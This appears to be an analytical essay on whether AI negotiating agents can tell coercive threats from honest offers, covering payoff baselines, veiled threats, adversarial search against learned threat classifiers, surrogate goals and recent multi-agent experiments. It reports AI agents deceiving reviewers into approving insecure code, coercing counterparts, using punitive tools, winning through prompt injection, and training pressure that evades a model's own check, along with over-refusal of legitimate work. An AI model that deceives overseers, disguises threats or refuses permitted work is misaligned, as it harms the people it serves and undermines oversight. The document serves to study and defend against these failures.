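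The recipient can also deter threats in advance. Someone with a reputation for being too stubborn to give in to threats, or unable to understand them, may never receive any. The recipient has to establish this reputation before the sender is committed, or both sides lose.

An agent that gives in whenever refusing would leave it worse off is an attractive target for threats. One that refuses every proposal with an unpleasant alternative will deter some threats, but will also miss good deals. To refuse threats and accept offers, an agent has to tell them apart.

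### One message with two labels

Suppose a firm that guards a company's warehouse sends the company's agent the message "Pay 3 or I stop protecting you." The company has 10 while protected, and the protection is worth 6, so it ends up with 7 if it pays and 4 if it refuses.

| Situation | Baseline | After paying | After refusing | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guards owe the protection under a contract already paid for | 10 | 7 | 4 | Threat |
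| The contract has ended and the guards owe nothing | 4 | 7 | 4 | Offer |

The words and payoffs are the same in both rows, and paying is better than refusing by 3 in both. The only difference is the date on a contract, which the message doesn't mention.

The other definitions can give different labels. If the contract ended last spring but the guards have kept coming for free, the company reasonably expects to have 10. By that standard the message is a threat, although the guards owe nothing. If the guards have been setting fire to warehouses themselves, Zimmerman's approach also gives a baseline of 10, because the company would not need protection without their interference. In that case the message is a threat even without a contract.

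Schelling's test depends on whether the guards would gain by leaving the warehouse. If guarding it costs them 2 and nobody is paying them, they save 2 by leaving, so their message only describes their incentives. If they also store goods there worth 5 to them and would lose those goods by leaving, they would end up 3 worse off. They would then need to persuade the company that they would leave anyway. The test does not depend on whether they owe the protection, since a firm can sometimes save money by breaking a contract.

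### A warning, a strike notice and a threat to sue

Ordinary business messages raise the same difficulty. The table uses the moral baseline for the strike and the lawsuit.

| Message | Fact that may be missing from the text | Threat if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One more step and you're dead." | What would cause the death | The speaker has a gun | A warning about a loose rock |
| "We stop work on Monday unless wages rise." | Whether the workers have agreed not to strike | They have | An offer to work on new terms |
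| "Pay what you owe or we'll sue." | Whether the debt is real | The sender knows it isn't | A lawful demand |

Warnings are harder to identify when the sender controls the outcome. An example in the lecture notes is an employer who announces that the factory will close if the workers vote for a union. If the employer would prefer to stay open and commits to closing to influence the vote, the announcement is a threat. If the employer would rather close than deal with a union, and says so only to inform people, it is a warning. The disputed case is an employer who really would close but makes the announcement to influence the vote. The workers could read the same notice in all three cases.

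A strike over a few cents is one of Schelling's examples of a threat, because the workers may lose more in wages than they would gain. It is also a threat if the baseline is what the employer expects, which is that people will come to work. But on the moral baseline it is an offer if the workers' contract has expired, because they owe the employer nothing and are setting the price of their future work. So whether a strike notice is a threat or an offer can depend on the definition, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

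With lawsuits, the cost of the case matters. Schelling mentions the threat of an expensive suit over small damages, which the sender would rather not bring. A supplier who can recover a large debt cheaply and says they will sue is only stating what they would obviously do anyway. On Wertheimer's account, neither of them is coercing anyone if the debt is real, because nobody has a right not to be sued for money they owe.

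A demand can be improper even when the threatened act is lawful. Suppose the supplier will drop a valid claim only if the customer withdraws an unrelated complaint about safety. Many people would find this objectionable even though the supplier is free to sue or not. Blackmail is often similar, since a blackmailer may have every right to publish the secret. Such cases are a problem for the view that a threat is wrong only if carrying it out would be wrong. The philosopher Stephen White suggests that these threats unfairly make the target responsible for whether the sender carries them out. On that view, a classifier has to consider how the demand and the consequence are connected, as well as whether each is acceptable on its own.

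### What a text-only classifier has to guess

To apply any of these definitions, an agent may need to know who is entitled to what, what the sender is able to do, and what the sender intends. Entitlement decides the warehouse case, and intention decides the factory case. Ability matters because a sender who can't carry out a threat has little power over anyone who knows that. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives a model a list of threats to ignore, such as a threat to kill someone who is immortal. Another is a protester's threat to stop watering their own houseplants unless a manufacturer ends a product line. The protester could easily do this, but the manufacturer wouldn't care.

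Sometimes the text contains the facts that distinguish a threat from an offer, or strong hints about them. When it doesn't, a classifier has to rely on how often similar wording has been a threat in the past. Suppose an agent receives "Pay 3 or I stop protecting you" 100 times, 70 of them from senders who owe the protection. A classifier that reads only the message must give all 100 the same label. It makes the fewest errors by labeling them all threats, which is wrong 30 times. More training examples of the same kind wouldn't reduce that number, but access to the contracts that show who owes protection would.

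The usual test of an attack on a classifier is whether a human reader would give the altered text its original label. That test has the same limitation here, because readers who see only the message can't know its label either. They might all agree and still be wrong. This problem is different from the cases where well-informed readers disagree about a paraphrase.

### What existing threat labels measure

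The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* distinguishes two senses of "threat". In the first, a speaker announces a harm without asking for anything, as in "I'm going to kill you". In the second, a speaker uses a possible harm to influence what someone does, as in "If you touch that, I'll slug you". The second sense is the relevant one for coercion.

Safety classifiers mostly detect explicit threats of violence. Perspective's threat score covers stated intentions to inflict pain, injury or violence, and Jigsaw's public collection of labelled comments has a similar category. OpenAI's category for threatening harassment is about as narrow. "I'm going to kill you" fits all of these categories whether or not it comes with a demand. The message from the warehouse guards probably fits none of them, even when it is clearly extortion, because it is polite and mentions no violence.

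Examples are scarce even for violent threats. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) reports that most hate-speech datasets have no genuinely threatening texts. The study tested models on six datasets, all containing the same 915 threatening texts mixed with 1,000 to 10,000 others. A tenth of each dataset was set aside for testing, so each test set would have had only about 92 threatening texts.

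Researchers who study bargaining between AI agents have written labels that describe coercion more closely. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a message counts as threatening if it implies bad consequences for not complying, uses coercive or punitive language, and aims to influence the partner. Neutral explanations of the rules and firm statements of preference don't count. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) labels a message a threat if the sender signals that it will worsen the other side's bargaining position unless that side gives way. A message doesn't qualify just because it sounds aggressive or mentions that the talks may fail.

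Both definitions sensibly separate threats from rudeness, but neither includes a test for entitlement. The driving study's example of a threat is "Lower your claim, or we will raise ours further," but bargainers are usually free to raise their claims. Under the same definition, the warehouse message would probably be a threat in both rows of the earlier table. That definition may be suitable for studying how agents talk, but an agent that refused everything it counts as a threat would turn down some good offers.

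*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could coerce one another. The researchers knew of no earlier study specifically about this. They define coercion as changing another agent's incentives by threatening and imposing costs, which again leaves out entitlement. Some models used tools that could punish the other agent, but mostly to take a routine step in their work. The researchers call this use "at most ambiguously coercive".

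*An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (2026) introduces 10,985 invented text-message conversations for training scam detectors. Some involve virtual kidnapping, in which a criminal pretends to be holding a relative and demands a ransom. These conversations show extortion, but a ransom demand has no legitimate version, so they can't teach a model to tell threats from offers made in similar words.

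I know of no dataset or classifier from 2025 or 2026 designed to make that distinction, though one may exist. A useful dataset would include pairs like the two warehouse cases, with the same message but different contracts, so that a model couldn't do well by reading the message alone.

### Veiled threats

So far the sender has stated the condition, but people who make threats often avoid doing so. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) gives the example of a visitor who admires a shop and adds that it would be a shame if something happened to it. The shopkeeper understands the threat even though the visitor never states it plainly.

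They explain the advantage with a legal example. A driver who has run a red light is considering bribing a police officer, but doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. An honest officer will arrest a driver who openly offers money. If the driver only asks whether there is a way to take care of the matter here, an honest officer may suspect a bribe but be unable to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Innocent drivers say such things too, and a failed arrest could lead to a complaint of false arrest. A corrupt officer doesn't need proof and can take the money.

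Suppose the bribe is $50, the ticket is $200, an arrest costs the driver $2,000, and half of all officers are honest.

| What the driver does | Cost with a corrupt officer | Cost with an honest officer | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Offers money openly | $50 | $2,000 | $1,025 |
| Hints | $50 | $200 | $125 |

If *q* is the share of honest officers and *c*<sub>0</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the bribe, the ticket and the arrest, an open bribe is better than silence only when

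$$q < \frac{c_1 - c_0}{c_2 - c_0}$$

With these numbers, fewer than 7.7% of officers would have to be honest. The hint is better than silence as long as any officers are corrupt. Hinting has an advantage only because a corrupt officer acts on weaker evidence than an honest one needs. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, develop the same idea of a speaker who hints because the listener may be cooperative or hostile.

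The same difference in evidence protects someone who makes a veiled threat. Suppose the guards write only that it would be a pity if the warehouse were left unprotected. The company would lose 6 if they left, so it is worth paying 3 if the company thinks there is more than a 50% chance that they will leave unless paid. A court would need to be much more certain to convict them, so if the company and the court both think there is a 70% chance that the message is a threat, the guards will be paid and not convicted.

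An AI agent may apply both standards itself. Suppose it pays whenever the danger is above 50%, but its classifier labels a message a threat only above 90%. At 70%, it will pay the guards and record the payment as an ordinary purchase, without applying its policy of refusing threats. Lowering the classifier's threshold to 50% would prevent this, but the agent would then refuse more honest sellers who mention what could go wrong.

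Being vague also has drawbacks for the sender. Schelling argues that a threat is most credible when it leaves the sender as little discretion as possible, because the recipient will look for signs that the sender could back down. A hint leaves the sender plenty of room to back down, and the recipient may miss it altogether. A sender can reduce the risk by starting with an innocent remark and becoming more explicit only if the recipient doesn't respond. Pinker and colleagues describe a driver doing this with an officer, beginning with the weather and working up to a suggestion that they avoid the paperwork.

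## Whether a learned threat concept would fall to the same search

A driver who begins with the weather and works up to the paperwork is searching, one remark at a time, for words that the officer will act on but can't object to. An AI counterparty, meaning the agent on the other side of a negotiation, could search much further. Its target would be the first agent's learned threat concept, which is whatever that agent picked up in training that sorts coercive threats from ordinary offers. The history of text safety classifiers suggests this argument:

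1. An agent that resists coercion relies on a learned classifier of proposals.
2. Learned text classifiers have generally failed under determined adaptive search.
3. A counterparty can carry out such a search.
4. The counterparty gains if the agent mistakes a threat for an offer.
5. A threat still works when its disguise makes the agent take it for an offer.

If all five premises hold, a capable counterparty will find threats that the agent gives in to without recognising them.

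The argument is an inference from research on other kinds of classifier. The closest experiments are by Smith and colleagues, but their AI agents mostly threatened one another openly, and nobody searched for wordings that would escape notice. Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Karbing, Torr and Hammond on how language models distinguish threats from offers, which may provide better evidence.

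### Judging payoffs instead of proposals

Premise 1 is false if an agent can resist coercion without classifying anything. For example, the agent could accept a deal only if it leaves the agent's owner at least as well off as if the counterparty had never got in touch. Wording a threat politely would not affect that comparison.

In the warehouse example, the policy leads the company's agent to the right decision in both cases without the agent having to decide whether the guards' message is a threat. The company ends up with 7 if it pays the guards' demand of 3. If the guards still owe the protection, the company would have had 10 without their message, so the agent refuses. If the contract has ended, the company would have had only 4, so the agent pays.

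It does have to estimate *n*, however. Suppose it isn't sure when the contract ends, and *q* is the probability it gives to the guards still owing protection. Then

$$n = 10q + 4(1 - q) = 4 + 6q$$

and the agent pays when 7 ≥ 4 + 6*q*, or when *q* is at most 0.5. Guards who do owe the protection have no need to disguise their demand. They only have to bring *q* down from, say, 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps by attaching an old draft of the contract with an earlier end date. The agent's error has moved from labelling the message to estimating the baseline.

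The definition of "no contact" is also a problem. If it means that the company had never dealt with the guards, the warehouse would be unprotected and *n* would be 4 even while the contract is in force, so the agent would pay. The policy is therefore still subject to the dispute about baselines that it seemed to avoid.

It is still an improvement where good records exist. The guards can't rewrite the company's copy of the contract, and ordinary software can look up the end date. They can then mislead the agent only about facts it can't or doesn't check.

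Experiments suggest that this is a large opening. In one setting, Smith and colleagues had an agent try to deceive a reviewing agent into approving insecure code. They sampled 30 approvals in which the first agent had not contradicted the documents. In 24 of them, the reviewer had downgraded the flaw at least partly because of a claim that no document covered, such as which internet traffic could reach the program. In a second setting, a privacy review, the reviewer had the relevant documents but still approved 48% of proposals when the other agent contradicted them, compared with 16% when it didn't. The agents chose when to lie, so the false claims may not explain the whole difference.

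A spending limit is a simpler payoff rule, though agents don't always keep to one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone its user had hoped to buy for $500. Software outside the model could enforce the limit. But a limit of 3 would let the company pay the guards whether or not they owed it the protection, so the limit would cap the company's loss without separating threats from offers.

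### Strong guards and clear categories

Premise 2 is too broad as of 2026. FAR.AI's automated toolkit found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, and red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's January classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. A well-funded developer can evidently make a classifier hard to defeat.

Those results may not carry over to coercion, partly because a universal jailbreak is a demanding standard of success. A counterparty may need only one message that works on one agent.

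Coercive threats are also a much less clear category than mustard gas. Some of the "errors" that a search finds will be cases that count as threats under one definition of coercion and offers under another, and retraining can't fix those until the developer picks a definition.

A developer could pick a narrow rule, such as "refuse to pay for anything that our records say the counterparty already owes us". It is about as clear as the rule on mustard gas, and a similar effort might defend it equally well. But it would miss blackmail, baseless lawsuits and protection rackets run by strangers. A developer probably has to choose between a rule that is easy to defend and one that covers most of what people mean by coercion.

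Language models' broader moral judgments are unstable even when nobody is attacking them. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), models endorsed a robbery more often when the prompt said that the person should not rob than when it said that they should. Many of the models most sensitive to framing reported 80% to 95% confidence. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that, in cases with little ambiguity, adding irrelevant but unpleasant text caused a 5% to 15% drop in a measure of how likely models were to choose the moral action. These studies are only analogies, since neither concerned threats. But if a learned threat concept is similar, a search would start with a classifier that is already unstable, and the agent's stated confidence would give its owner little warning.

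### One conversation or many copies

One objection to premise 3 is that a negotiation is short. If each new wording has a 2% chance of working, a counterparty that can send four messages has about an 8% chance of succeeding. The agent can also remember earlier attempts and walk away.

Even so, a few messages can make a considerable difference. In three oversight settings, Smith and colleagues let an agent seeking approval send up to four messages. The table shows how much its approval rate rose above the rate without special instructions.

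| Instruction to the agent seeking approval | After one message | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 5.0 points | 15.9 | 24.5 | 31.3 |
| Persuade | 1.5 | 9.3 | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Coerce | 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Part of the increase comes from the reviewer having more chances to say yes. But an agent whose argument failed could also read the reply and try a different one.

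Replies from a negotiating agent can be more useful to an attacker than a filter's verdict. When the reviewers in these settings rejected a proposal after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. An agent that names the coercion builds a reputation for refusing threats, which, as Schelling argued, can deter them. But it also tells the counterparty that it detected the threat and that a different wording is worth trying. Declining without giving a reason reveals less, but it is also a weaker deterrent.

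A counterparty can do most of its searching before the negotiation starts. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that allowed this. In it, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then met in about 120,000 negotiations over furniture, a lease and a job. Before the final round, participants had five days to test their instructions in a practice environment. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so participants were practising against the model their agents would face.

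The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that got opposing agents to reveal their bargaining positions, and it then pushed back whenever they proposed anything worse than what they had revealed. This suggests that a trick developed in practice can work on agents that other people have instructed, at least if they share an underlying model, though the trick here was neither a threat nor an evasion of a threat concept. The agent with the best overall results had instructions to hide its strategy from counterparts, so some participants had foreseen the problem.

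Real deployments may offer similar opportunities. MIT Sloan (2026), announcing the study's publication in *PNAS*, names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale. Suppose a company runs 500 copies of one agent, and a group of suppliers sends each copy a different disguised threat. With a 2% success rate, about ten would work, though no copy would have seen more than one attempt. The group could then use those ten wordings on all the other copies. The company could notice the pattern by monitoring all the negotiations together, but no copy could notice it from its own memory.

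If the agent's model has open weights, the counterparty doesn't need any of this and can practise the attack on its own machine. Otherwise, it can practise on a similar model and hope the attack transfers. Premise 3 is therefore weak for a single negotiation with an unfamiliar agent, but strong for a widely used agent that stays the same for months.

### What an error is worth

A mistake by the company's agent is worth 3 to the guards. Whether that justifies a search depends on how often they can use the result. Suppose a search costs $14,000 and each successful threat brings in $300. The guards would lose money if they used the result against only one warehouse, but would make a profit of $16,000 if it succeeded against 100 warehouses that use the same agent.

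The counterparty may also lose goodwill. The prompt-injection agent in the competition ranked in the bottom 4% for how opposing agents rated negotiating with it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents reached deals more often, but in negotiations that ended in a deal, dominant agents got better terms and warm ones got worse terms. They measured dominance, not threats, so these results are only weak evidence about how much a negotiator gains by making threats. A disguised threat might avoid most of the ill will, because the agent would treat it as an ordinary offer.

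Another way to weaken premise 4 is to change what the counterparty wants. A surrogate goal is a harmless target that an owner makes an agent care about, to draw threats away from real targets. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working there, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about them in 2017. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares a surrogate goal to a honeypot.

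Suppose a rival demands that Bob's business leave a local market, and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business. Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal by instructing it to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing. But he can still lose the market if the agent gives in, which a surrogate goal doesn't prevent.

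They should, however, remove much of the reason for disguising threats. This is a fairly direct inference. If the agent responds to both kinds of threat in the same way, the rival gains little by hiding either. A rival who threatens to burn money needs the agent to recognise the threat, since the agent would otherwise have no reason to care.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* tested several methods on 101 invented scenarios. The most successful method overall depends on a language model first recognizing whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model translates the surrogate threat into the corresponding ordinary threat and responds to the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. Its responses to surrogate threats were very close to its usual responses to ordinary ones.

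The method assumes that burning the money costs the rival as much as the advertisements would. A rival could look for something that costs almost nothing but that the model mistakes for a surrogate threat, such as burning counterfeit notes. Some models made this kind of mistake without any search, taking "burning money" as a metaphor for wasting it and giving in to pointless threats until the researchers clarified the instructions. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that neither side may know exactly how attractive a threat against the surrogate is compared with an ordinary one. If the surrogate threat looks less attractive, the rival will probably keep threatening the real target.

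### A threat has to be understood

Premise 5 faces the most interesting objection, which is that a threat can't move an agent that doesn't understand it. Suppose refusing raises the agent's estimate of the chance of harm by *u*, the harm would cost *L*, and the counterparty wants a payment of *c*. Suppose also that the agent's threat concept gives the message a score *s* and flags it above a threshold *τ*. For a disguised threat to succeed, two things must be true at once:

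$$uL > c \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \le \tau$$

In the warehouse example *L* is 6 and *c* is 3, so *u* must be above 0.5.

An attacker who wants to get a request past a guard model has an easier problem, because a request in code may confuse the guard model but not the chatbot behind it. A negotiating agent that judges proposals for itself both screens them and responds to them. If the guards put their demand in a code that the agent can't read, the threat concept may give the demand a low score, but *u* will be close to zero and the guards won't get paid.

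This comprehension constraint rules out any disguise that hides the consequence of refusing. If the agent flagged all messages with a high *u*, the constraint would rule out every disguise, but the agent would also flag an honest offer from guards whose contract has ended. That offer has exactly the same *u*, because refusing it would also leave the warehouse unprotected. To accept it, the agent needs a threat concept that depends on something besides the consequences, such as who owes what or why the sender would leave. A disguise can change how the agent judges these things while keeping the consequences clear.

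For example, guards who owe protection until December might write in October, "Your cover is due for renewal at a fee of 3. We'll keep the crew on site once payment arrives." The agent understands that nobody will guard the warehouse if it doesn't pay, but it classifies the message as a renewal and pays. Unlike a veiled threat, the message is clear about what will happen. It misleads the agent only about whether the guards are entitled to withhold protection. People who send fake invoices rely on the same confusion.

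The constraint is weaker than it looks for two other reasons. Some agents will have a separate filter that reads incoming messages, so the filter and the agent could again interpret the same message differently. The three-step method for surrogate goals may have a milder version of this problem, since the model detects threats in one conversation and decides how to respond in another.

The second reason is that an attack might lower *s* without changing the text's meaning. An irrelevant trigger placed before a review can reverse a classifier's output while the review stays readable. Understanding a threat and labelling it may be separate processes within one model, and nobody seems to have tested whether a trigger can disrupt the labelling without disrupting the understanding.

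Finally, a language model may give in without having anything at stake. In preliminary tests for the surrogate-goal study, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, about as frequently as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions not to give in to pointless threats. They suggest that people rarely make such threats in the text that models learn from. If someone threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, a reader will reasonably guess that the person being threatened has some reason to dread it. The study used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old, and newer models may reason better about what they stand to lose.

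### How models respond to open threats

The experiments by Smith and colleagues best show how more recent models behave. In the oversight settings, the agent seeking approval could use tools to harm someone, for instance by filing a complaint against the reviewer or a named employee. The table covers rejections that followed a threat.

| Reviewing model | Named the coercion | Said that it had no bearing on the decision |
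|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60% | 53% |

The models could clearly recognise an open threat, at least in the cases where they refused. They also had help, such as the code reviewer's written policy that business pressure was irrelevant to how serious a flaw was.

Approvals are harder to interpret. In the messages that approved a proposal after a threat, 71 sentences mentioned the threat or its costs, but none gave either as a reason for approving. The other agent nearly always argued its case as well, so the threats may have had no effect. Or the reviewer may have given in to the threat and used those arguments to avoid admitting it. If so, an owner can't always tell from an agent's stated reasons whether a threat has worked.

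A fourth setting is closer to ordinary bargaining. Two agents arranged a meeting for their users, and one was told to get the time its user preferred. That agent scored 1 for the preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a time that was bad for its user or for no meeting. The table shows how much the average score changed when the researchers told the agent to use coercion.

| Agent making threats | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
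|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −0.29 | +0.50 | +0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |

Kimi used threats to get almost everything it sought from Gemma, but its threats backfired against Claude. When Gemma refused a threat in the oversight settings, it had usually named it as one, so its concessions here may not come from failing to recognize threats. An agent can recognize a threat and still decide that giving in is the better choice. In that case, improving its threat concept would change nothing unless its owner also gave it a policy of refusing.

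Refusing often meant ending with no meeting, though. Across all the pairs, coercion won the preferred time in 53.5% of negotiations, compared with 2.7% without it, but 44.7% of the negotiations with coercion ended with no meeting. That 44.7% may be somewhat too high, because these negotiations had a limit of eight turns and the others had twelve.

Deception was more effective. It won the preferred time in 69.7% of cases, and only 13.4% of negotiations failed. Many disguised threats are partly lies. Guards who pretend that a contract needs renewing, for example, make a false claim about what they owe. The reviewers in these experiments resisted false claims much less well than open pressure, so disguised threats would probably succeed more often than open coercion did, but the experiments didn't test them.

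### Honest offers that look like threats

An agent can also make the opposite mistake of refusing an honest offer because it resembles a threat. Suppose the company's agent receives 1,000 proposals. Of these, 980 are honest and would each gain the company 3, and 20 are threats that would each lose it 3. Catching every threat saves at most 60, and refusing just 20 honest offers cancels that benefit, which is a false positive rate of just over 2%. This calculation leaves out deterrence, which could justify a higher rate if refusals discouraged many future threats.

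Models trained to be cautious make comparable mistakes in other fields. For instance, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies safety-tuned models' tendency to refuse authorised defensive cybersecurity work.

The study of surrogate goals checked for false alarms with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. Some used the word "threat" in another sense, as in a bush fire that threatens a house with money in it. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points. A single instruction describing the surrogate goal changed it by a little over 5 points when the models could reason first, and by more than 10 when they couldn't. A separate detection step seems to limit false alarms, although the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to cause them.

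Someone might well want the company's agent to mistake a harmless offer for a threat. A rival security firm would benefit if the agent took the honest guards for extortionists. The rival could spread a story that the guards set fire to warehouses, or slip a menacing sentence into a document that the guards will forward. A counterparty that regrets an offer could phrase it as an ultimatum, so that the agent refuses and takes the blame for the failed deal.

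This attack is probably easier than disguising a threat, because the comprehension constraint doesn't apply. The attacker only needs to change the label, not pressure the agent to pay, so even a meaningless string would work if it raised the score enough. Lowering the threshold would make the attack easier, as with the pictures that Shi and colleagues altered.

### The agent's own threats

If an agent checks its own messages with the same threat concept it uses on incoming ones, it will miss the same kinds of threats in both. An agent that mistakes a false renewal notice for an ordinary offer may also send one.

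An adaptive search could defeat a learned threat concept even without a malicious counterparty. A developer who trains an agent to claim as much value as possible rewards whatever wording gets concessions. If the developer also penalises messages that the threat concept flags, training favours messages that apply pressure without being flagged. This amounts to an adaptive search against the agent's own check. No experiment has shown this happening with threats, but the dominant agents in the negotiation competition got better terms when they reached a deal, so the incentive seems real.

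The ambiguous tool use that Smith and colleagues observed may be an example. When they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to coerce a reviewer, it refused in 95% of runs across the three oversight settings and almost never put a threat into words. Yet in 73% of the code review runs, it used a tool that could punish the reviewer, nearly always to record the review as blocking the software's release. If that was coercive, a check of only the model's messages would have missed it.

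The wording of a situation can also affect what a model does. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested models in the same simulated crisis in English and Japanese. Claude Opus, playing a country in a desperate position, launched a nuclear strike in 90% of the English runs and 43% of the Japanese ones. Claude Sonnet, playing a country in a dominant position, launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Sonnet launched in only 8% of the English runs in which it used moral vocabulary. The study can't establish whether the moral language restrained the model or merely accompanied a decision not to launch.

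Telling a model who is entitled to what may help. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight leading models play out a dispute between allies over Greenland. The models escalated much less when the prompts emphasised Greenland's right to self-determination, at least in English. A company could give its agent a list of what it owes each supplier and have the agent check its demands against the list before sending them.
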